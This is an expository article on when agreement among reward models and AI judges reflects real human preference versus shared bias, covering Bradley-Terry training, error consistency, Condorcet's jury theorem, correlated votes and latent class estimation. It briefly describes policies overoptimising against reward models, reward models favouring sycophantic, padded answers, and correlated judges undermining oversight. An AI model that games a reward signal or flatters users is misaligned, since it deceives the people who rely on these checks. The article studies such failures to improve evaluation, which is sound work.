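# When agreement between reward models signals true preference and when it signals shared bias

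## What does it mean for two reward models to agree?

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, an estimate of how much people would like that answer. Developers use this number to improve chatbots and other language models because many of the qualities they want, such as clarity, tact and humor, have no formula, and paying people to read every answer a model writes during training would be too expensive. Reward models are cheap to run but often wrong, so a common precaution is to run several and check whether they agree.

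Agreement between two reward models sometimes makes their verdict more trustworthy. But many reward models are built from the same few pretrained language models and trained on overlapping collections of human judgements, so a mistake in one can easily appear in others. It is hard to tell whether an agreement reflects what people prefer or a shared bias, partly because "agree" and "what people prefer" each have more than one meaning.

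### How developers build a reward model

Reward models are trained on preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label marking the preferred one. Human annotators supply many of the labels, though *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a test suite for reward models, also lists automatic checks and the verdicts of language models as sources. Some annotators use a graded scale, such as the one for early versions of the chatbot Claude, which had eight points and no option for a tie. According to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on these methods, almost everyone reduces the grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, so slight and overwhelming preferences look the same in the training data.

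To make the model itself, a developer takes a pretrained language model, the base model, and adds a small layer that turns its internal representation of the text into a single score. The link between scores and labels is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r₁ and r₂ for the scores of two answers to one prompt. Then

P(answer 2 beats answer 1) = σ(r₂ − r₁), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

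The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose answer 2 scores 1.5 and answer 1 scores 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so answer 2's predicted win rate is about 73%. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

Training compares these forecasts with the labels. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* derives the usual penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose answer 2 and 1.31 if they chose answer 1. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, pair after pair, to lower the average penalty.

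The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give a forecast of 73%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, proves more generally that adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt changes no preference probability, so a score of 1.5 is meaningful only relative to other scores for the same prompt.

Much of the research on agreement is about judges rather than reward models. Judges are general language models prompted to grade or compare answers. Judges and reward models can perform about equally well. When Malik and colleagues tested more than 100 models in 2025, the best reward model scored 84.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted as a judge, scored 79.5%. But judges have not learned from preference data in the way just described, so findings about them may not apply to reward models.

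### What the scores are for

In best-of-n selection, a language model (the policy) writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees the top scorer. The policy itself stays as it was. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, changes it: the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, write the quantity to maximise as

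average of r(x, y) − λ · KL(new policy ‖ starting policy).

Here r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x. The KL divergence measures how far the new policy's distribution of answers is from the old one's, and λ sets how heavily that difference is penalized.

Both procedures select for high scores, and an answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Stronger selection picks more overrated answers, which leads to overoptimisation (pushing a score up until true quality stalls or falls).

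Hence the ensemble, several reward models whose scores the developer combines. If different models make different errors, a bad answer that fools one of them should get a poor score from the rest. Eisenstein and colleagues print a real case in which one reward model gave an off-topic answer a positive score and the ensemble dampened the error. The combined score can be the mean, the median or the minimum, or the mean minus the standard deviation, which marks an answer down when the models diverge on it. In their summarisation tests, the average score of five reward models picked summaries out of 64 candidates that beat the starting policy's 90% of the time. A single reward model managed 85%. (A larger reward model, trained on the same preference data, decided who had won, so the figures may flatter both.)

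Researchers also use agreement as evidence outside ensembles. For the factuality part of *RewardBench 2*, Malik and colleagues asked two language models separately whether each answer was accurate, and kept a label only where both agreed. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) built a reward model from dozens of separately scored criteria and checked it by comparing its rankings with those of established reward models. They took the resemblance only as a sign that the rankings were plausible. Closer agreement "need not imply better alignment", they wrote, because models trained on preference data can reward faults such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

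### Same winner, same ranking, same score

Here are made-up scores from three reward models for three answers to one prompt.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 2.0 | 11.0 | 2.0 |
| Answer 2 | 1.0 | 10.9 | −1.0 |
| Answer 3 | −1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

All three models rank answer 1 first, and best-of-n selection uses only the top answer. A and B also rank the other two answers in the same order, while C swaps them. A rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are, from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two models put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for A and B and one third for A and C. Spearman's correlation, which is calculated from the differences in rank, is 1 for A and B and 0.5 for A and C.

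Most of the gap between the raw scores of A and B is the meaningless constant. Both models rank the answers in the same order, but they differ in the margins, which matter. By the Bradley-Terry formula, A gives answer 1 a 73% chance of beating answer 2, the runner-up, and B gives it 52%.

Real reward models can also give very different scores while ranking answers similarly. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every word and word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models' average scores ranged from about −30 to about 17. Their rankings all correlated positively, though some much more closely than others. Rankings that correlated across the whole vocabulary could still have different top answers. Of two models from the same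 developer, one ranked "LOVE" first and the other "freedom".

The stray constant is a problem for ensembles. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the median or minimum of the models' scores is meaningless if each model has its own zero point for each prompt. They fixed this by adding a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

How often two models pick the same winner also depends heavily on the number of candidates. Eisenstein and colleagues compared summarisation reward models built on separately pretrained base models. With two candidates, a pair of their 3-billion-parameter models picked the same one 78% of the time. This fell to 40% with 16 candidates and 26% with 64. Random picking would give 50%, 6% and under 2%, so agreement relative to chance rose with the number of candidates. Models can also disagree when the candidates are equally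 good. *RewardBench 2* includes prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow", where "red" and "green" are equally good answers. A reward model that strongly favours either is wrong, even if another model shares its preference.

### The agreement that accuracy alone produces

Even on two-way choices, a high rate of agreement can provide almost no information. If two models each pick the right answer 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they are both right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of items and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. With only two options, two wrong models must pick the same answer, so they agree on 82% of items.

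Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, used this calculation to compare image classifiers with people. For accuracies p₁ and p₂, the expected overlap is

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

The overlap expected by chance between two models rises with their accuracy. It reaches 90.5% when both are 95% accurate, according to *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models. The study concludes that raw overlap "mostly restates accuracy". *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about language models on multiple-choice questions. Two wrong models may pick different wrong options on these questions, so 90% accuracy guarantees an expected overlap of only 81%.

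The remedy that Geirhos and colleagues adopted is to subtract the expected overlap and ask how much of the remaining room the models fill:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

This measure, κ, is called error consistency. A value of 0 means the models' errors overlap no more than independent errors would, and 1 means the models are right and wrong on exactly the same items. Suppose the two 90% accurate models agree on 91% of items. That is only nine points above the 82% expected from independent errors, but κ is 0.5, and the share of items both get wrong rises from 1% to 5.5%.

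### Truth, habit and coincidence

In an invented example, a prompt asks what year the Berlin Wall fell. One answer is "1989." The other gives the wrong year, 1990, in four tidy paragraphs about the Cold War that also praise the question as fascinating.

Two reward models may both score "1989" higher because both have learned the right date, or because both are biased towards short answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports how well five reward models told correct from incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems. Four did better when the correct solution was concise; one of them scored 81% in that case and 56% when the correct solution was verbose. The fifth did better when the correct solution was verbose, scoring 84%, compared with 50% when it was concise. Two models can therefore agree on the right answer because they share a length bias, and that bias can be towards shorter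 answers as well as longer ones.

If both models favour the four paragraphs, the most likely cause is a feature unrelated to the date. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and judges preferred structured answers in 89.5% of comparisons and verbose ones in 60.1%, and looked for the cause in the training data. Longer answers are overrepresented among the preferred answers in preference datasets, according to work collected in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). Two teams that share no code can both train on data skewed this way and produce models with the same bias. Eisenstein and colleagues show this shared bias in an ensemble where every member gave a positive score to a long-winded reply that failed to answer the user.

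The match could also be a coincidence. One model might reward the headings while the other has some quirk about answers that consist of a bare number. Two models with no information about which of two answers is better would still agree half the time. A single agreement fits all three explanations. Over many items, however, unrelated errors coincide only as often as the formula above predicts, whereas a shared bias toward padding shows up wherever there is padding.

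### What counts as the true preference

Whether favouring the four paragraphs is an error depends on what a reward model should predict. The narrowest target is the label, the choice one annotator made on one occasion. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, cautions that such labels are not ground truth as labels in a mathematical dataset are. Annotators work under instructions and time pressure, and reasonable annotators may disagree. They may also reward confidence in a wrong answer, and the one who liked the Cold War essay may never have checked the date.

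A broader target is the majority view, the answer that most people in some population would choose. Training on many people's labels pushes a reward model in that direction, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooling does not yield a neutral "human preference". The result depends on how the developer sampled the comparisons and on the formula that turned them into scores. (What to do when people split is a problem in its own right.)

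The difference between these two targets can make accurate models appear to share a flaw. Suppose that 70% of annotators would choose one particular answer on each pair in a set, and that two reward models always pick the majority's choice. If both are tested against one fresh label per pair, each is "right" 70% of the time, they agree on every pair, and their error consistency is 1, the maximum. They look like two copies of one flawed model, but all their errors come from noise in the labels.

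The 3-billion-parameter summarisation reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues matched about 71% of human labels. If their errors were independent, two of them would agree on about 59% of pairs, but they agreed on 78%. The comparison is rough because accuracy was measured on labelled pairs and agreement on summaries written by a policy. The extra agreement could come from a shared bias, or from a shared ability to judge quality that the noisy labels understate.

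Finally, true preference can mean what people would want on reflection, with time to check the facts and think about what they were asking for. Lambert's lecture draws on the economists Amartya Sen, who argued in 1973 that what people choose is not the same as what they prefer, and Albert Hirschman, who argued in 1984 that people have preferences about their own preferences. Someone might enjoy flattery, for example, and still wish they didn't. Given five minutes and an encyclopaedia, nearly everyone would choose "1989" over the padded answer. By that standard, two reward models that favour the padded answer share a bias, even if most annotators, in a hurry, favoured it too.

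Most studies measure only the label or the majority view. Where a question has a checkable answer, researchers can use correctness as a stand-in for what people would prefer on reflection. Malik and colleagues chose accuracy-based tests for *RewardBench 2* partly because preference labels are subjective. This approach works for dates and sums, but not for one of Lambert's examples, a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, where the only evidence of quality is which poem people say they like.

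## How much does agreement prove, and how much less when errors are shared?

Suppose several reward models compare two answers to a prompt, each votes for the answer it scores higher, and one answer is better by the developer's chosen standard of preference. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, studied the same situation with people in place of models, and most later work on agreement builds on his theorem. Nearly everything below is mathematics about idealised voters, so it applies to reward models, judges or human jurors only as far as they meet its assumptions.

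### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states the theorem for a group that chooses between two options by majority vote. It assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that voters err independently, so learning that one voter was wrong does not change the chance that another was. Under these assumptions, a larger group (of odd size, to avoid ties) is more likely to be right, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as it grows.

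If three voters are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With five voters the majority is right 83.7% of the time, and with nine, 90.1%.

In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) use the theorem to calculate that if 100,000 voters are each right 51% of the time, their majority is right with a probability of about 0.99999999987. A modern democracy would then almost never get a yes-or-no question wrong. They conclude that one of the theorem's premises must be false, and they argue that it is independence.

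### What a unanimous vote proves

Condorcet's theorem gives the chance, before anyone has voted, that the verdict will be correct. A developer who already has a unanimous vote needs to know the chance that this verdict is right, and can calculate it with Bayes' rule.

Call the answers A and B, and suppose that before the vote each is equally likely to be the better one. Each model is right 70% of the time, whichever answer is better. If A is better, all n models vote for A with probability 0.7ⁿ. If B is better, they all vote for A by mistake with probability 0.3ⁿ. So after a unanimous vote for A,

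P(A is better) = 0.7ⁿ / (0.7ⁿ + 0.3ⁿ).

For three models this is 0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027), or 92.7%. Five agreeing models give 98.6% and nine give 99.95%. Every extra vote for A multiplies the odds on A by 7/3.

The starting odds matter too. If the developer had good reason to think B was three times as likely as A to be better, three votes for A would raise the probability that A is better to only 81%.

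Multiplying 0.7 by itself is valid only if the models' votes are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know which answer is better, knowing one model's vote doesn't help us predict another's. Many votes will still match because the models are accurate, but the assumption rules out any other reason for them to match.

### Adding a shared cue

Now suppose the models have another reason to agree. On 30% of items, every model follows the same cue, such as picking the longer answer, and the cue points to the better answer 70% of the time. On the other 70% of items, the models err independently, as before.

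Each model is still right 70% of the time on both kinds of item, so testing the models one at a time would not reveal the change. But there are now two ways to get a unanimous vote. The models can all follow the cue, or they can reach the same verdict independently. Adding the two together,

P(all right) = 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.7ⁿ

P(all wrong) = 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3ⁿ

and the chance that a unanimous verdict is right is the first divided by the sum of both. For three models that is 0.4501 / (0.4501 + 0.1089), or 80.5%.

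| Models, all agreeing | Right, if errors are independent | Right, with the shared cue | Unanimous votes that come from cue items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84.5% | 78.3% | 42% |
| 3 | 92.7% | 80.5% | 54% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 78.1% | 72% |
| 9 | 99.95% | 72.6% | 91% |

Beyond three models, unanimity becomes weaker evidence as the panel grows. The last column shows why. On cue items the panel is always unanimous, whatever its size. On the other items unanimity becomes rarer as the panel grows: three models all agree on 37% of them, five on 17% and nine on 4%. So when nine models agree, they have very probably all followed the cue, and if they have, their agreement is no stronger evidence than one vote. As the panel grows further, the chance that a unanimous verdict is right falls towards 70%, the accuracy of the cue.

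Even if the models shared the cue on only 1% of items, the chance that a unanimous verdict is right would peak at 97.1% with six models and drop to 94.0% with nine. Nine agreeing models would then be wrong about once in 17 times, compared with about once in 2,000 if their errors were independent.

A split vote can be more reliable than a unanimous one. In the 30% example, a single dissenting vote proves that the item is not a cue item, so the calculation for independent errors applies again. An eight-to-one majority is right 99.7% of the time and a six-to-three majority 92.7%, compared with 72.6% for a unanimous vote. These figures assume that the cue completely controls every model. In a real panel, the one dissenter may be the only model without the bias.

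### Witnesses who all pick the same man

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) showed that the same effect can arise with human witnesses at police line-ups. Its witness error rates came from an earlier experiment in which people saw a simulated crime and then tried to pick out the culprit. In that experiment, 48% of witnesses failed to identify the culprit when he was in the line-up, and 80% picked somebody when he was absent. If those picks were spread at random across a line-up of six, an innocent suspect would be chosen about 13.3% of the time. An identification is therefore about four times as likely if the suspect is guilty (52% against 13.3%), so several independent identifications should add up to a strong case.

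Gunn and colleagues then allowed for a small chance that the line-up was faulty, perhaps because the suspect was the only person who matched the description. In a faulty line-up, each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty. If half of all suspects are guilty and 1% of line-ups are faulty, confidence in the suspect's guilt peaks below 95%, when three witnesses all agree, and falls as more do. If only one line-up in 10,000 is faulty, confidence peaks at five witnesses, and ten who all agree are weaker evidence than three.

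The line-up calculation relies on strong assumptions: a line-up is either completely fair or badly biased, a fault affects every witness or none, and a faulty line-up carries no information about guilt. With enough unanimous witnesses, the probability of guilt therefore falls back to 50%. In the shared-cue example it falls only to 70%, because the cue is informative. Gunn and colleagues chose the fault rates for illustration, though they suspect that rates below 1% are too optimistic for real line-ups.

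They also consider a fault that only weakens the evidence, using laboratory tests on a Roman pot as the example. Confidence first falls as a fault comes to seem likely. But if each faulty test still gives a little independent information, enough tests will eventually identify the right answer, and confidence rises again. Similarly, more votes can overcome a bias that only makes each reward model less reliable, so it is a smaller problem than a bias that makes all the models copy the same cue, in which case extra votes add nothing.

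Ancient Jewish law had a rule that fits this reasoning. The Sanhedrin, which tried most capital cases with 23 judges, acquitted a defendant whom all the judges found guilty. The Talmud gives a procedural reason, which is that the court had to delay sentencing until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence. Gunn and colleagues also find a statistical case for the rule. In their line-up model, 23 unanimous witnesses would leave the probability of guilt barely above one half.

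### Common causes and the limit on a majority

Voters can share errors without communicating. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government that asks a group of economists, late in 2007, whether a recession is coming, and prevents them from talking to one another. The economists use the same theories to interpret the same published figures, which may make the banks look healthier than they are. Even bad weather can make several of them wrong on the same day, if it gives people headaches. If one economist turns out to be wrong, it is more likely that the figures were misleading, and so more likely that the others were wrong too.

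The economists' errors become independent again if we hold all of these common causes and the true answer fixed. Dietrich and Spiekermann call the causes and the answer together the "problem" that the voters face. But holding the problem fixed undermines Condorcet's other premise, competence, because a voter who is usually right may be wrong more often than not on a problem with misleading evidence. Dietrich and Spiekermann's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls this a fundamental tension. Independence is plausible only when we take many facts about the situation as given, but then it is no longer plausible that voters are competent on every problem.

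Their solution is to assume less competence. Voters may do badly on some problems, but for any amount x, problems on which they are right with probability ½ + x must be at least as common as problems on which they are right with probability ½ − x. If voters also do not influence one another and are all as competent as each other on any given problem, enlarging the group never makes the majority less accurate. But its accuracy now tends to the share of problems on which voters are more often right than wrong, plus half the share on which they are right exactly half the time, rather than to 100%.

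The shared-cue example meets these conditions. The cue points to the better answer on 21% of items (0.3 × 0.7) and to the worse one on 9%. On the remaining 70%, the models are independent and usually right. A huge panel would get everything right except the 9%, so majority accuracy cannot exceed 91%. With smaller panels, the majority is right 75.9% of the time with three models, 79.6% with five and 84.1% with nine.

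So adding models makes the majority verdict better on average but makes a unanimous verdict less trustworthy. The majority improves on items where the models err independently, because the other models outvote the errors, but a large panel hardly ever agrees unanimously on those items.

If hard problems are common enough, though, a larger group can be worse than a single voter. In another example from Dietrich and Spiekermann, voters are right 99% of the time on half the problems and 49% of the time on the other half. A single voter is right 74% of the time overall. A very large group is right on nearly all the easy problems and wrong on nearly all the hard ones, so it is right about 50% of the time.

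### The effective number of votes

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources carries as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. That smaller number is a convenient summary of the dependence, and a simple version of it comes from the variance of an average.

Suppose k models make errors with the same variance σ², and any two of them have errors with correlation r. The variance of their average error contains k terms for the models themselves and k(k − 1) terms for the pairs:

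variance of the average = (1/k²) × [kσ² + k(k − 1)rσ²] = σ² × [1 + (k − 1)r] / k.

If the errors were independent, r would be 0 and the variance would be σ²/k. The correlated panel is therefore as precise as a smaller independent panel of size

effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

As k grows, the effective number approaches 1/r but never exceeds it. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) applies the formula to the scores of reward models and judges, after converting the scores to a common scale. The formula also works for votes if we count a right vote as 1 and a wrong vote as 0.

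In the shared-cue example, two models are both right with probability 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.7² = 0.553, compared with 0.49 if they were independent. Dividing the difference, 0.063, by the variance of a single vote (0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21) gives a correlation of 0.3. At that correlation, five models count as 2.3 independent models, nine count as 2.6, and no panel counts as more than 3.3. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine language-model judges and found that they counted as 2.2.

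Krishna Ladha studied how much correlation Condorcet's theorem can tolerate in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes* (working paper 1991, journal article 1992). According to the summary in Kaniovski's *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2008), both parts of the theorem hold if the average correlation between voters stays below a limit, which gets stricter as the group grows. Pivato's *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (2017) generalises the part about very large groups: a suitable voting rule still converges on the right answer if the average covariance between voters shrinks as their number rises. The shared-cue panel does not meet this condition, because its correlation is 0.3 at any size. A developer could meet it only by keeping the average correlation falling as more models joined.

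The effective number of votes measures how precise an average is, not how far to trust a unanimous vote. If we treat the five models as 2.3 independent ones in the Bayesian formula, we get 87%, when the correct figure is 78.1%. For nine models, we get 90% instead of 72.6%. The effective number keeps rising as the panel grows, even though unanimity becomes weaker evidence.

Correlations between pairs of voters do not fully determine how the voters' errors combine. Five voters can be right or wrong in 32 combinations, each with its own probability. The voters' individual accuracies and pairwise correlations, plus the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1, give only 16 equations for those 32 unknowns. Kaniovski proves one theorem in which positive correlation makes the majority less accurate and another, for a different family of distributions, in which correlation does not affect the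 majority's accuracy.

A variation on the easy-and-hard example shows how much can depend on this. Half the items are now easy, with each model right 95% of the time, and half are hard, with each model right 45% of the time. Within each half, the models err independently. Average accuracy is again 70%, and the correlation between two models again rounds to 0.3.

| | Shared cue | Easy and hard items |
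|---|---|---|
| Unanimous vote of five is right | 78.1% | 94.0% |
| Unanimous vote of nine is right | 72.6% | 99.3% |
| Majority of nine is right | 84.1% | 68.9% |
| Majority of a huge panel is right | 91% | 50% |

With the shared cue, a big panel's majority is fairly reliable but its unanimity is suspect. With easy and hard items, unanimity is fairly reliable and the majority is suspect, because on hard items each model is only slightly more likely to be wrong than right. All nine rarely make the same mistake, although a majority often does. A developer who knew only the models' accuracies and pairwise correlations could not tell which column applied.

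## Can each model's accuracy be worked out from the votes alone?

The examples so far took each model's accuracy, 70%, as known. In practice, a developer has to measure it by checking the model's choices against costly and imperfect human labels. Doctors have the same problem when they have no perfect test to compare a medical test with. Statisticians found a way to estimate the error rates of several imperfect tests or people purely from how their verdicts match and differ. The method works well if errors are conditionally independent, but tends to overestimate accuracy if they aren't.

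### The Dawid-Skene model

The best-known version comes from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979). Their setting was patient records in which several doctors enter different answers and nobody knows the right one. In one of their examples, described in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988), five anaesthetists graded patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale.

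The model assumes that every item has a true label that nobody observes, and that every rater has a table of error rates. An anaesthetist's table lists how often he or she awards each of the four grades to patients of each true grade. The model also assumes conditional independence, so the probability of a set of votes, given the true label, is the product of the matching entries in the raters' tables.

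With only two answers to choose from, the table shrinks to two error rates per rater, and for reward models it can shrink to one. A reward model scores each answer separately, so its vote doesn't depend on which one the developer calls A. If the developer assigns the names A and B at random, each is the better answer half the time, and a model is right equally often in both cases. (A judge that reads both answers side by side may favour whichever comes first, so it needs the full table.)

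The labels and the accuracies are both unknown, but each would be easy to estimate if the other were known. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm starts with a guess for one, uses it to estimate the other, and then keeps re-estimating each from the other. Suppose three reward models compare 100 pairs of answers. All three agree on 44 pairs, model 3 is outvoted on 30, model 2 on 14 and model 1 on 12.

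We first treat the majority's choice as the truth. Model 1 matches the majority on 44 + 30 + 14 = 88 pairs, so its provisional accuracy is 88%. Model 2's is 86% and model 3's is 70%.

The expectation step uses these accuracies to calculate how likely the majority is to be right on each kind of pair. Models 2 and 3 outvote model 1 on 12 pairs. If the majority is right, only model 1 made a mistake, which has probability 0.12 × 0.86 × 0.70 = 0.072. If the majority is wrong, only model 1 was right, which has probability 0.88 × 0.14 × 0.30 = 0.037. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.037), or 66%. The same calculation gives 99% when all three models agree, 95% when model 3 is outvoted and 74% when model 2 is.

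The maximisation step then recalculates each model's accuracy, counting each probability as a fraction of a correct answer. Model 1 gets 0.99 of a point for each of the 44 unanimous pairs, but only 0.34 for each of the 12 where it was outvoted. Its total is 86.5 out of 100. The algorithm then repeats the expectation step with the new accuracies.

| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | In the end |
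|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of model 1 | 88% | 86.5% | 86.3% | 90% |
| Accuracy of model 2 | 86% | 83.7% | 83.2% | 80% |
| Accuracy of model 3 | 70% | 63.3% | 61.3% | 60% |
| Majority right when it outvotes model 1 | 100% | 66% | 58% | 40% |

The estimate for model 1 dips and then rises slowly for dozens of rounds, which fits Dawid and Skene's description of the algorithm as "slow but sure". The final estimates of 90%, 80% and 60% are correct, because these are exactly the votes that independent models with those accuracies would produce on average. The algorithm recovered all three accuracies without any labels.

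When the two weaker models outvote the best one, they are right only 40% of the time, so a developer who has run the algorithm would overrule the majority on those 12 pairs.

### Three agreement rates, three accuracies

For choices between two answers, a shortcut makes it clearer where the information comes from. A vote counts as +1 for answer A and −1 for answer B, and the truth is coded the same way. A model's edge is twice its accuracy minus one, so a model that guesses at random has an edge of 0 and a perfect model has an edge of 1.

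The product of a model's vote and the truth is +1 when the model is right and −1 when it is wrong, so its average is the model's edge. The product of two models' votes is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree, so its average is twice the agreement rate minus one, which a developer can calculate without knowing the truth. If the models' errors are independent, this average also equals the product of their edges, e₁e₂.

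In the example, models 1 and 2 agree on 74 pairs, models 1 and 3 on 58, and models 2 and 3 on 56. Therefore

e₁e₂ = 0.48, e₁e₃ = 0.16, e₂e₃ = 0.12.

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third leaves only model 1:

e₁² = (0.48 × 0.16) / 0.12 = 0.64.

So model 1's edge is 0.8 and its accuracy is 90%, as before. The other two follow in the same way.

Two models' votes are not enough to work out their accuracies. If we know only that models 1 and 2 agree on 74% of pairs, their accuracies could be 90% and 80%, 84.6% each, or 100% and 74%. When raters can have different error rates for the two labels, two raters leave five unknowns (two error rates each, plus how common each label is), but their votes provide only three independent facts. Walter and Irwig show that three is the smallest number of raters that gives as many facts as unknowns, with seven of each. *Transport-Safe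 Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) proves the corresponding result for language-model judges.

Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that the accuracy of just two tests can be worked out from their results alone if doctors use them on two populations in which the disease is not equally common, and each test has the same error rates in both. It is doubtful that judges' error rates stay the same in this way. Ameur and colleagues cite figures for three judges that graded web-browsing agents. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of attempts, but 18% to 48% among the longest third.

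Even with three models, the votes alone do not determine whether the models are usually right or usually wrong. Reversing the sign of every edge leaves the three products unchanged, so the votes in the example fit accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40% just as well as 90%, 80% and 60%. The usual remedy is to assume that most raters do better than chance, but this can fail on a particular set of items. If a developer collects pairs in which the longer answer is the worse one, three models that favour length may all be right on only 40% of them. Because the formula assumes the models beat chance, it would give them accuracies above 50%.

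Weak models also make the estimate unstable, because the formula divides by a product of edges, which can be close to zero. *Fast and Three-rious* (2020), a study of labeling data with many rough rules instead of people, proves a bound on the average error that grows with the fifth power of one over the smallest edge, so halving that edge makes the bound 32 times as large. *Comprehensively identifying Long Covid articles with human-in-the-loop machine learning* (2022) applied the three-way calculation to rules for sorting medical papers and ignored any pair of rules whose agreement might be due to chance.

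### When shared errors look like skill

All of this depends on the models having no reason to agree except the truth. Return to models that are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, each has an edge of 0.4, the product for any two is 0.16, and they agree on 58% of items. If they follow a shared cue on 30% of items, they agree on all of those and on 58% of the rest:

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.58 = 70.6%.

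An agreement rate of 70.6% means an average product of 0.412. Its square root gives an edge of 0.642, so the formula estimates every model's accuracy at 82.1%. The formula counts all the extra agreement as skill. This also inflates confidence in individual verdicts, since the estimated accuracies imply that a unanimous vote of three is right 99.0% of the time, when the true figure is 80.5%.

No amount of extra data would reveal the mistake, because three independent models with 82.1% accuracy would produce the same voting pattern as the 70% models with the shared cue. In both cases, all three models would agree on 55.9% of items, and each would be outvoted on 14.7%.

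The estimates can be worse if only some of the models share the cue. Suppose models 1 and 2 share it, model 3 judges every item independently, and all three are still right 70% of the time. The formula gives 82.1% to models 1 and 2 and only 62.5% to model 3, even though model 3 differs only in that its mistakes are independent of theirs. When models 1 and 2 outvote model 3, the estimated chance that they are right is 92.7%, but the true chance is 60.8%.

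Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, simulated groups of three and four raters and found that raters with linked errors appeared more accurate than they were, while any independent raters in the group appeared less accurate. The same thing may have happened in data that Walter and Irwig analysed, in which three radiologists read the chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers. They estimated that two of the radiologists missed about a quarter of the men with thickened lung linings and the third missed 36%. The third may have been less skilled, but Walter and Irwig note that the figures would also fit if the other two tended to make the same errors.

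### Checking the method where the truth is known

Medical statisticians call these methods latent class models, and have tested them on cases where a reliable answer was available but kept out of the calculation. *Insights into Latent Class Analysis* (Pepe and Janes, 2005) used the results of three hearing tests on 666 people. The model estimated that the tests detected 84%, 76% and 90% of people with a hearing impairment, but judged by the reference diagnosis, they detected 66%, 63% and 75%. The model's estimates of the false alarm rates were less accurate, at 13%, 13% and 31%, when the true rates were 40%, 36% and 54%.

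The unanimous results are the relevant comparison for agreement among reward models. For the 207 people who tested positive on all three tests, the model estimated a 99% chance of impairment, but only 63% were impaired. For people who tested negative on all three, it estimated a chance below 1%, but 23% were impaired.

Pepe and Janes could confirm that the tests' errors were linked only because they had the reference diagnosis. Three tests provide just enough data to fit the model, with none left over to check it. Pepe and Janes "caution strongly" against using the method with only three tests.

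*When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) discusses a survey in which a latent class model badly underestimated one kind of error. Researchers asked 954 University of Maryland graduates, in three different wordings, whether they had ever received a bad grade, then checked the answers against the registrar's records. For one wording, the model estimated that 2.1% of those with a bad grade had failed to report it, but the records showed 26.2%. For another, the model estimated 1.2% and the records showed 25.0%. Few people claimed a bad grade they didn't have, and the model estimated that error rate almost correctly.

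A likely reason is that someone who hides or has forgotten a D will probably deny it however the question is worded. The model sorted the graduates into the two groups that best explained their answers, and those groups reflected whether graduates admitted to a bad grade more closely than whether their records showed one.

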